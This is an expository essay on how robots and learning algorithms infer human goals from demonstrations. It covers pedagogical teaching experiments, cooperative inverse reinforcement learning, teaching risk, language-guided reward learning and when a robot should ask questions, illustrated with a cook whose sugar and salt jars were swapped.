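Ho and colleagues tested the idea in *Showing versus Doing* with two online experiments. In one, 59 participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "show" group's bonus depended on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but not know the goal. For two of the goals, one of the equally short routes was more revealing because fewer of its steps also led towards another goal. The show group took the revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials for each of these goals, compared with 1.05 for the do group.

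This happened even though reaching a goal already revealed which one it was. The model predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but participants in the show group swerved more often on the way there, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it.

In the other experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points per visit, which gives eight possible reward functions. The do group took efficient routes. The show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on them even when they could have used plain white tiles, and looped back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 in the do group. A standard IRL algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true rewards better from the show group's routes than from the do group's.

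The two groups earned about the same number of points. Safe tiles and extra steps carried no penalty in this task, so people could teach while losing few points. The result therefore doesn't show how much they would give up to teach.

*Communication in Action* includes an experiment in which participants had to give up points to teach. Eighty participants crossed a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked three times in four, and weak ones one time in four. All participants knew which kind they had, but those in the show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind it was.

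The show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round, and more of their jumps risked landing on a red tile. In simulations, a teacher who assumed that observers only count how often jumps succeed jumped more but took no extra risks. A teacher who assumed that observers reason about her aims did take extra risks, because trying to jump over a red tile shows that she expects to succeed. Even a failed jump can convey this, much as Meltzoff's toddlers could tell what the adult was trying to do when his hands slipped.

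### Does it help observers to know?

If teaching works as the recursion describes, observers should do better when the demonstrator is teaching, and better still when they know it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, tested both predictions with all 464 routes from the coloured tiles experiment. New participants each watched one route and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of these participants that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

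Watching a route from the show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5. Being told that the partner was teaching multiplied them by about 1.14, whichever group the route came from. Participants were also more confident in both cases. Most of the benefit came from the teaching itself rather than from knowing about it. In the experiment with jumper tiles, 320 observers judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak. The show group's routes more than doubled their odds of being right, but telling them about the teaching made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge could add little because observers had only two possibilities to choose between.

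How children respond to a demonstration can depend on whether they know it is meant for them. *Communication in Action* reanalyses a study by Butler and Markman (2012) in which an experimenter, while tidying up, put a wooden block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. For some children he appeared to drop it and exclaimed "Oops!", for others he placed it there on purpose without engaging them, and for others he first said, "Look, watch this." The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the experimenter had addressed them. When he hadn't, it made no detectable difference whether he had seemed to act by accident or on purpose. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

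### Robots that explain themselves by moving

The same reasoning applies when the robot is the demonstrator and a person is watching. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) credits Dragan and colleagues with distinguishing predictable from legible robot movement. A movement is predictable if people who already know the goal would expect it, which usually means it takes the shortest route. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can work out the goal early.

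When a robot reaches for one of two neighbouring objects, a straight path is predictable but leaves its goal ambiguous. Curving away from the other object early on makes the movement more legible, though less efficient. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual measure of legibility as the probability an observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early part. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that earlier studies confirmed that legible movement conveys a robot's intent better.

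A robot teacher also depends on its model of the person, who learns during the lesson. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a delivery robot that goes two steps out of its way to avoid mud. A person who sees this knows that the robot dislikes mud, but might overestimate how much. The robot therefore next shows a case where avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. Its penalty for mud is only equal to that for three steps, so it drives straight through. When Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations based on what the person was likely to expect at each point, people predicted the robot's behaviour better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones.

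### Teaching as a joint game

In cooperative IRL, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both are rewarded according to the human's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as an expert would without the robot is not always the human's best strategy, even if the robot assumes the human is acting that way.

In their example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignores the robot, she will make two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that initially considered all preferences equally likely will infer only that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, which is worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.04 less, but the robot will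 infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more.

The robot in this example is a literal learner, so the human can teach it even though it does not recognise that she is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate. Whether designers should build robots that look for such teaching is a separate question, because a robot can misjudge whether a user is teaching.

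### Which mistake is worse?

A robot might take teaching for ordinary behaviour, or ordinary behaviour for teaching. Milli and Dragan compare the two mistakes. They write U for the payoff that the human and the robot share, which could be the reward the robot later earns or the accuracy of its inference, and prove that:

U(teacher, expects teaching) ≥ U(teacher, literal learner) ≥ U(literal demonstrator, literal learner) ≥ U(literal demonstrator, expects teaching)

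The proof has one step for each inequality. A learner that expects teaching makes the best possible response to a teacher, so no other learner does better with her. With a literal learner, the teacher does at least as well as a literal demonstrator, because she plans for that learner. The literal learner makes the best possible response to a literal demonstrator, so a learner that expects teaching can't do better with that demonstrator. So expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching is never better, and usually worse, than failing to notice a teacher.

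The theorem holds for any task under three assumptions. Both parties must have the same payoff. Each learner must respond optimally to the demonstrator it assumes. With a literal learner, the teacher must do at least as well as someone who isn't trying to teach, though she doesn't have to be perfect.

The last inequality holds if we score the learner's single best guess, or if we use the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes, and a learner does best on it by reporting its actual posterior. The walk to the fridge appears to violate the inequality, since a literal cook got 0.61 from the learner that expected teaching and only 0.56 from the literal learner. But those figures are the average probability given to the true goal, which a learner maximises by putting all its probability on the likelier goal. That average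 is therefore the wrong score for a learner that reports its actual posterior.

| Cook | Learner | Correct best guesses | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Expects teaching | 85% | −0.42 |
| Teaching | Literal | 85% | −0.49 |
| Literal | Literal | 65% | −0.63 |
| Literal | Expects teaching | 65% | −0.74 |

The learner that expects teaching scores worst with a literal cook because it infers too much from the direct path. In its model, a cook who wanted the fridge would have gone round the table, so it gives the fridge a probability of only 0.18.

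However, the theorem doesn't determine which learner to build. It compares a teacher paired with a literal learner to a literal demonstrator paired with a learner that expects teaching, but a designer chooses only the learner. She has to weigh what the robot gains by expecting teaching when the demonstrator is teaching against what it loses when the demonstrator isn't, and the theorem doesn't establish which is larger. On the log score above, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.11, so expecting teaching is better only if the chance that the cook is teaching is above roughly 60 per cent. This threshold would change with other numbers.

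### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then ran both kinds of learner on the routes that Ho and colleagues' participants had taken over the coloured tiles. They measured how often each learner's best guess was the true reward function. As the theorem predicts, the learner that expected teaching did significantly worse on the do group's routes than the literal learner did on the show group's routes.

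Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better in the show group, where participants were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the learner that expected teaching did better, so real teachers must differ from the model in some way that affects which learner does better.

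Some people in the show group may not have been teaching, which is one way they could depart from the pedagogic model. The literal model fitted 30 per cent of the show group better than the pedagogic model did, compared with about 90 per cent of the do group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the show group's mixture, the learner that expected teaching was right 90 per cent of the time, about ten percentage points less than with perfect teachers, while the literal learner's accuracy barely fell. The learner that expected teaching still did better, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. They conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unknown ways.

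A better model of people didn't help either. Assuming that each participant mixes literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the show group's moves far better than either pure model, but a learner that used this assumption inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting what people do and inferring what they want are different tasks. They construct a small example with two goals and three possible acts, in which the model that predicts the acts better is worse at recovering the goals. (The example is slightly contrived, since one goal occurs twice as often in the data as the other although the learner's prior treats them as equally likely, and the worse model's error happens to compensate for this.)

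The data therefore support the claim that people teach when they have a reason to, but not the use of this particular model of teaching to interpret their demonstrations. Human observers seem to do better. Knowing about the teaching helped them a little in one experiment and did not hurt them in the other. They may have a looser idea of what a teacher does. A robot could also infer whether it is being taught. In *Communication in Action*, a simulated observer that began unsure whether it was being taught judged the show group's routes more likely to be deliberate lessons than the do group's.

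### Learners that practise on themselves

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) avoid modelling human teachers by making both teacher and learner machines. Two simulated robot arms handle three coloured blocks, with 35 possible goals. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is farther away, and the goal is to bring blue and green together. An ordinary teacher might move blue to green, which also brings blue close to red. A pedagogical teacher instead moves green to blue, away from red.

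The pedagogical teacher learns this during training by trying to infer its own goal from each successful attempt, with an extra reward if it is right. In 500 situations where two goals could be confused, an ordinary teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64 per cent of the time and a pedagogical one 9 per cent. The "pragmatic" learner is trained with the same kind of extra reward. The table shows how often each learner correctly inferred the teacher's goal.

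| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

The benefit is largest when demonstrations are scarce. The pragmatic learner did well even with an ordinary teacher. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because the learner doesn't assume that it is being taught. It infers which goal would have led it to act the same way itself, and its training makes its own behaviour under different goals easier to tell apart. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither the teacher nor the learner has a model of the other. The teacher also tells the learner after each demonstration whether its guess was right, feedback that the cook's robot may not get.

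Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a newer argument for expecting teaching by showing that a literal learner can be impossible to persuade. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The next block must go at the side for shape X, but it can go at the side or on top for shape Y.

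Suppose the robot initially assigns X a probability of 0.25. A perfectly efficient literal builder always puts the next block at the side for X, and does so half the time for Y. After a block at the side, a literal robot therefore assigns X a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. Y is still more likely, so the robot completes Y. A block on top would rule out X entirely. The person who wants X therefore can't get it built with either move. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

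One round of reasoning about each other resolves the ambiguity. Someone who wants Y can see that putting the block at the side would leave the robot partly unsure of her goal, so she has a reason to put it on top. A robot that expects this can infer X when the block is at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where both players can work out such a one-to-one match between actions and goals, a single round is enough to reach an optimal strategy for the whole game.

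They also answer the worry about robots that wrongly expect teaching. They argue that such a robot responds more to what a person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, so she has more control over the result. This helps someone who knows how the robot will interpret her. But a person who wants Y and casually puts a block at the side will now get X, which is the kind of error that concerned Milli and Dragan. Their approach may suit people who work with the same robot every day and can learn how it responds, while Milli and Dragan's may suit people whom the robot merely watches.

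### Mistakes the teacher doesn't know about

Teaching can close the gap between the targets when the cook can see why it would open. In the kitchen where the sugar jar has a wrong label, "salt", her friends will conclude that she wants salt. If she knows about the label, she can predict this and let them taste a pinch before she starts. (This works only if the learner can tell the two apart, and a robot that records nothing but the shape and position of jars can't.)

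The case of the swapped jars is different because she doesn't know about the swap. She expects the robot to see her take sugar from the left jar, so she has no reason to change anything, and teaching may even make her more likely to take the salt. Suppose she weights each reach by the square of the literal learner's posterior, as she did on the way to the fridge. She expects the learner to assign sugar a probability of 0.9 after a reach to the left and 0.1 after a reach to the right. She therefore reaches left, and takes the salt, with probability 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, compared with 0.9 if nobody were learning from her.

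The robot also becomes more confident in the wrong answer. If it assumes that she knows the layout and is teaching, it gives salt a probability of 0.99 after a single reach, compared with 0.90 if it assumes that she is just cooking. It expects a teacher to be careful and so unlikely to slip, and a slip is the only way it could explain the reach if she wanted sugar.

A robot that assigns a probability of 0.8 to her having an outdated belief does better. It gives sugar a probability of 0.79 after one deliberate reach, compared with 0.74 after an ordinary one. But that probability cannot rise above 0.80, the same limit as when she reached left on a thousand ordinary mornings. One deliberate reach helps the robot as much as two ordinary mornings of watching because it rules out slips sooner, but it provides no evidence about what she believes.

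Kaplan's gesture was deliberate too. He pointed over his shoulder to make clear which picture he meant, but the more carefully he aimed at that place on the wall, the more certain his visitor would have been that he meant Agnew's. Teaching would help him or the cook only if it led them to discover the mistake, as it might if he turned round to check his aim or she tasted the sugar before showing it to the robot.

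## Can language and questions correct a misleading demonstration?

A demonstration can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who guides a robot arm across a cluttered table to teach it to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop on the table, but she concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes the laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. Standard IRL infers from this inconsistency that she doesn't care how close the coffee gets to the laptop, and the robot later carries the cup uncomfortably close to it.

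The demonstrator could correct the robot with a sentence, or the robot could ask her a question. Neither will help if the robot cannot represent what she cares about.

### Features the learner lacks

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that can't observe everything the reward depends on. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner sees only some of these features, or only certain combinations of them. Their measure of the danger is the teaching risk:

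teaching risk = the largest difference in true reward that a change of size 1 in the features can make without the learner detecting it

They scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1.

Suppose the cook values each extra spoonful of sugar in a cake at 0.8 and each extra spoonful of butter at 0.6. A robot that detects sugar but not butter will miss an extra spoonful of butter, so its teaching risk is 0.6. A robot that only weighs the bowl will detect extra butter, but not butter that replaces the same weight of sugar. For this robot, an undetectable change of size 1 swaps about 0.71 of a spoonful of sugar for the same amount of butter, or the reverse (because 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1). The swap changes the reward by 0.71 × 0.8 − 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.14.

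| What the robot can measure | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Sugar and butter separately | 0 |
| Only their combined weight | 0.14 |
| Only sugar | 0.6 |
| Only butter | 0.8 |
| Neither | 1 |

If the robot matches the cook in everything it can detect, its shortfall is at most the teaching risk times the size of the difference between their cakes. Suppose she adds three spoonfuls of each ingredient. A robot that can't detect butter may add three of sugar and no butter, for a shortfall of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Haug and colleagues prove a similar bound for a robot that matches her only approximately.

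A perfect demonstration can be the wrong one to give such a learner. In their example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle square. An expert would go to the right-hand end and alternate between the last two squares. The learner could match everything it sees of this by going to the left-hand end, which is the worst thing it could do. A teacher who instead alternates between the third and fourth squares earns less herself, but the worst match is then to alternate between the second and third. (This comparison leaves out policies that choose at random.)

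The better remedy is to give the learner the missing feature, for example by installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk most. On simulated grids, it worked much better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's performance with every possible addition. Learners often did well even when their teaching risk was fairly high, so the bound is pessimistic.

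Even a teaching risk of zero would not save the cook's cake, because the bound, like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, only limits how much worse the robot can do than its demonstrator.

### Marking what matters

A learner can also have too many features. If the robot records the colour of every lid, it may conclude from a few demonstrations that the cook likes blue. To prevent this, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and trains one reward function for many such preferences.

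1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers that make up the state. These give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. The model marks each number as relevant or irrelevant, and the resulting list is the mask.
2. A neural network takes the state and the instruction and predicts a reward. Training raises the reward of the demonstrated paths relative to other paths, as in maximum-entropy IRL.
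3. Training also adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn, and penalises the network if the predicted reward changes.

The network therefore minimises:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × average change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

λ sets how much the mask counts relative to the demonstrations. In the kitchen, the instruction "get the sugar" would make the contents of the jars relevant and the colours of the lids irrelevant. Training would then penalise a reward function that favours blue lids, even if the cook had only taken sugar from a jar with a blue lid.

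A simpler method would delete the irrelevant numbers, but then the network couldn't recover if the language model wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant. With the penalty, strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask. Deletion performed poorly when Hwang and colleagues tried it with masks from the language model.

Instructions are often vague. If someone says "Stay away", the robot doesn't know from what. Hwang and colleagues give another model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 has to complete the instruction in a way that explains why the person didn't take the shortest path. If the person's path rises higher above the table than necessary, the model might answer "Stay away from the table". When several completions fit, it may return two.

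On six simple preferences, each about one object, the model's answers included the correct instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. The completed instructions also produced better masks than the vague ones.

| Instruction | Share of the numbers marked relevant that really were | Share of the relevant numbers that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by the language model | 71% | 88% |
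| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Hwang and colleagues compared their method, Masked IRL, with an earlier one that also gives the network the instruction but uses no mask. The reward functions learned with Masked IRL picked the better of two paths up to 15 per cent more often, and the method needed up to 4.7 times less data. When the instructions were vague and the preferences new, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a success rate 21.4 per cent higher than the earlier method with the vague ones. In a test with a real robot and 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen paths and the best available ones was 44.8 per cent smaller with Masked IRL.

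### Carrying an intention into a new setting

An instruction for one kitchen may not cover the objects in another. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) have a language model infer the purpose behind the demonstrations and use it to interpret new objects. Someone who packs a paintbrush for an art class probably wants art supplies, so they would also welcome modelling clay. A robot that compares pictures may instead pack a dish scrubber because it looks like a paintbrush, and one that compares words may pack a toothbrush.

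The language model compares the person's demonstrations with default movements in the same scenes and lists three possible motives in order of likelihood. It then turns these into a question about the objects, such as whether something is an art supply. In a new scene, it matches each object to one from training that serves the same purpose, or marks it as a distraction. If it matches clay to a paintbrush, for example, the robot applies its old reward function as if the clay were a paintbrush, without retraining.

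In simulation, Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. Their method picked the better of two movements more often than methods based on pictures, words or a language model without an inferred motive. It beat the next best method by 20 per cent when the robot packed a bag or filled a drawer, and by 7 per cent when it carried a mug or swept objects away from a spill. A real robot arm correctly favoured the clay when packing art supplies and a phone when storing valuables.

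These results depend on how broadly the model describes the purpose. Clay belongs with a paintbrush if the purpose is to pack art supplies, but not if it is to set aside painting supplies. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in this respect, and that their system can't yet abstain when its guess is uncertain.

The cook reaches for salt when she wants sugar. If the model infers that she is adding seasoning, the robot may look for soy sauce in a kitchen without salt, which extends her mistake to new ingredients. If the model infers that she is collecting baking ingredients, it is right, but salt fits that description as well as sugar does. A description broad enough to include what she wanted may be too broad to identify which jar the robot should fetch.

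### Asking about what varies

Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for help instead. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, starts from a change to the Boltzmann rule. The usual rule has one β for the person's reliability, but here each feature has its own:

probability of a path is proportional to exp(sum over features of β × weight × amount of the feature)

If the person in the coffee example pays no attention to the laptop, β for that feature is 0, and her paths look the same whether she gives the laptop a large weight or none. Demonstrations reveal only the product of attention and weight, much as which closed jars the cook reaches for reveals only her beliefs and tastes combined.

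To find neglected features, the robot measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some who attend to the feature and some who ignore it. Suppose that variation like hers is eight times as likely from a demonstrator who ignores the laptop. If the robot initially gave both possibilities equal probability, it now assigns a probability of 8/9, or about 89 per cent, that she wasn't consistently attending to the laptop. The method does this for every combination of features and picks the most probable one.

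The robot still can't tell whether she forgot the laptop or doesn't care about it. It says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks her to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. When it learns from both sets of demonstrations, it gives the new ones a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, and does the reverse for the original ones.

Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. The method generally learned better rewards than asking about random features did, and came close to a version that was told which features the demonstrator had neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, there was little to correct, because paths that did well on the other three features also did well on height.

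Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. Before the participants gave more demonstrations, the robot either offered no guidance, showed them how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure of. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour.

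Most of this advantage came from the weighting. When the robot named a feature but treated all demonstrations alike, the reward got worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the weighting assumes that people attended to a particular feature, and that assumption is well supported only when the robot has named the feature. Participants reported focusing on the feature the robot named, whereas those who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem.

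The study probably makes the method look better than it is, because the robot always named the right feature. Even so, people interpreted its request differently. Some moved the cup as far from the laptop as they could, while others brought it closer to show what distance was safe. Participants also didn't find the task easier when the robot named the feature. Five preferred that version, five preferred to watch the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance.

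This method would detect the cook whose sleeve sometimes catches on the shelf, because she takes sugar on some mornings and salt on others. But the cook whose jars someone has swapped takes salt nearly every morning. The robot expects such steady behaviour from someone who is paying attention, so it would have no reason to ask her about the ingredient.

### When the words share the mistake

An instruction can correct for a demonstrator's false belief if it doesn't depend on that belief. If a cook wrongly thinks the sugar is in the left jar, "I need sugar" is still correct, but "get me what's in the left jar" repeats her mistake. If she misreads "two spoonfuls" in a recipe as "three", she will both say three and add three, so comparing her words with her actions won't reveal the error.

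Masked IRL might not learn the right goal even from "I need sugar". The instruction leads the language model to mark the contents of the jars as relevant, but the mask doesn't specify which contents are better. The network learns which are better from the demonstrations, which show salt, so it may learn to fetch salt when someone asks for sugar. Correct demonstrations with similar instructions could prevent this, but every demonstration from the kitchen with the swapped jars reinforces the mistake.

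Vague instructions are even more dangerous. If the cook says only "get me some of that", the language model has to infer what she wants from her demonstration, in which she took salt. The method assumes that the demonstration is correct and uses it to complete the instructions, but the cook's demonstration is wrong.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a method that similarly assumes the expert is right. A model that judges images was rewarding robots before they had finished their tasks, so the method used three expert demonstrations per task to find better instructions. The new instructions described objects and their positions more precisely, and in one example they eliminated the false rewards on the demonstrations. This works well for repairing a loose instruction if the expert is right. But if the cook were the expert, the method might change "put sugar in the bowl" to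 fit salt instead.

A conflict between words and actions could instead be a warning that the demonstration is misleading. If the cook says "sugar" but takes salt, she has probably made a mistake, and a learner that models her beliefs could work out that she doesn't know about the swap. Masked IRL, GIFT and Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying do not represent such beliefs.

No published study appears to have tested any of the three with an instruction that repeats the demonstrator's mistake, or with a demonstrator who has a false belief. Hwang and colleagues tested vague instructions, not mistaken ones. Merker and colleagues told participants all four objectives in advance and reminded them before each condition, so the participants may have been inattentive but weren't misinformed.

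Related experiments provide limited evidence about what might happen. *FuRL* (2024) compared instructions for robots that learn from a vision-language model's rewards. More detailed instructions sometimes helped the robots learn faster, while the meaningless instruction "None" usually led to poor results. The researchers warn that a misleading instruction could trap a robot in bad behaviour, but the "None" result doesn't test this because "None" is uninformative rather than misleading.

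*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) concerns robots that receive a new instruction partway through a task. Earlier, weaker versions of the system often ignored the new instruction. Once the gripper had approached an object, the robot tended to grasp it anyway, perhaps because that usually came next in the training data. If other systems have the same tendency, a robot that has reached for the salt may still pick it up after a cook says "No, the sugar."

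### What a language model takes for granted

All three methods rely on a language model to predict what people usually want. Merker and colleagues use one to filter the features the robot may ask about, instructing it to keep those "a typical human would consider necessary" and leave out any whose importance is unclear. GIFT prompts its model to consider "how humans might act in similar scenarios". These instructions are sensible, but they direct the model toward the conclusion a competent observer would draw, which is the public target. If a cook has an unusual reason to keep one spoon away from the flour, such as a guest's allergy, the filter may drop that feature and the robot will never ask about it.

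Common sense can still help a robot infer what the cook intends, because a strong enough prior for sugar outweighs a single reach for salt. If a cake recipe on the counter leads the language model to give sugar a prior probability of 0.95, a robot that assumes the cook knows the layout still gives sugar a probability of 0.68 after she takes salt.

Now suppose another cook knows the layout and takes salt on purpose, for a salted caramel filling. The robot again gives sugar a probability of 0.68, but this cook wants salt. If each cook takes salt a second time, the probability of sugar falls to 0.19 for both. That corrects the robot's view of the second cook but makes it wrong about the first. The robot can't get both right without evidence about what each cook knows.

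Language models might supply such evidence if they kept track of what each person has seen. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*. The models read a full account of events in simulated households and had to say where each person believed various objects were.

| Model | Beliefs correct from the full account | Beliefs correct when also told which object locations each person had seen or heard about |
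|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The best models did very well, but ability varied even among the strongest. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 35.7 per cent of the beliefs that should have stayed the same because the person had learned nothing new, compared with 7.6 per cent of those that should have changed. The cook's belief should stay the same, because she has learned nothing since the swap.

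Correct information about people's beliefs also didn't guarantee good decisions. When Yin and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs, every model almost always correctly predicted where a person would look for an object. In a separate calendar test, however, Claude Opus 5.5 identified everyone's beliefs correctly but found the best schedule for someone with those beliefs only 67.9 per cent of the time.

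The household results are encouraging for a robot that has watched the jars move, because the best models did well even when they had to work out who had learned what. But the models read a written record of every event and didn't have to infer anyone's goal from a mistaken action. Only 247 of the 2,852 beliefs were outdated, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how models would handle cases like the cook's.

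### When is a question worth asking?

If the robot can't work out what the cook wants, it can ask, though the question interrupts her. Suppose fetching the wrong jar is a loss of 10 and asking is a loss of 1. The robot that thinks she probably hasn't noticed the swap gives sugar a probability of 0.74 after one reach. If it fetches sugar without asking, its expected loss is 0.26 × 10 = 2.6. If her answer would make clear what she wants, asking first reduces the expected loss to 1, so the robot should ask.

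Asking can be worthwhile even if the cook sometimes answers wrongly. If her answer is right 95 per cent of the time, the robot's expected loss is 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5, which is lower than the 2.6 expected without asking. Asking stops being worthwhile if she is right less than 84 per cent of the time.

The choice of question matters more. Suppose the robot points to the left jar and asks, "Is this the one you want?" A cook who wants sugar and doesn't know about the swap will say yes, and so will a cook who wants salt and does know. A yes rules out a slip, but it raises the probability of sugar only from 0.74 to 0.80. A no would make salt the better choice. The expected loss is 2 after either answer, and asking adds 1, for a total of 3, so the robot would have done better not to ask.

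Asking "Do you want sugar or salt?" avoids this problem because the cook can answer correctly without knowing where either is. The robot could also tell her what it knows. In some examples from *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that reason about people's beliefs, the assistant knows that someone has moved an object but can't see where it went. The correct response is to remind the person who returns that the object has moved. In the same way, saying "Someone has moved the jars" would give the cook a reason to look, even if the robot didn't know which jar held the sugar.

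But a robot asks only if it is uncertain about its conclusion. If it shares the friends' assumption that the cook knows the layout, it gives salt a probability of 0.9. It then calculates an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 from fetching salt, which is no more than the loss from asking, so it has no reason to ask. If sugar really has a probability of 0.74, the expected loss from fetching salt is 7.4.

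A robot that expects to use the recipe often has more reason to ask, since one answer could prevent the same mistake many times. If it will fetch the ingredient ten times, even the overconfident robot expects a total loss of 10 and should accept a loss of 1 to ask a question. It should ask early, because after watching the cook take salt on three mornings, it puts the probability of sugar at 1 in 730, and a question would be worthwhile only if the robot expected to fetch the ingredient more than 73 times.
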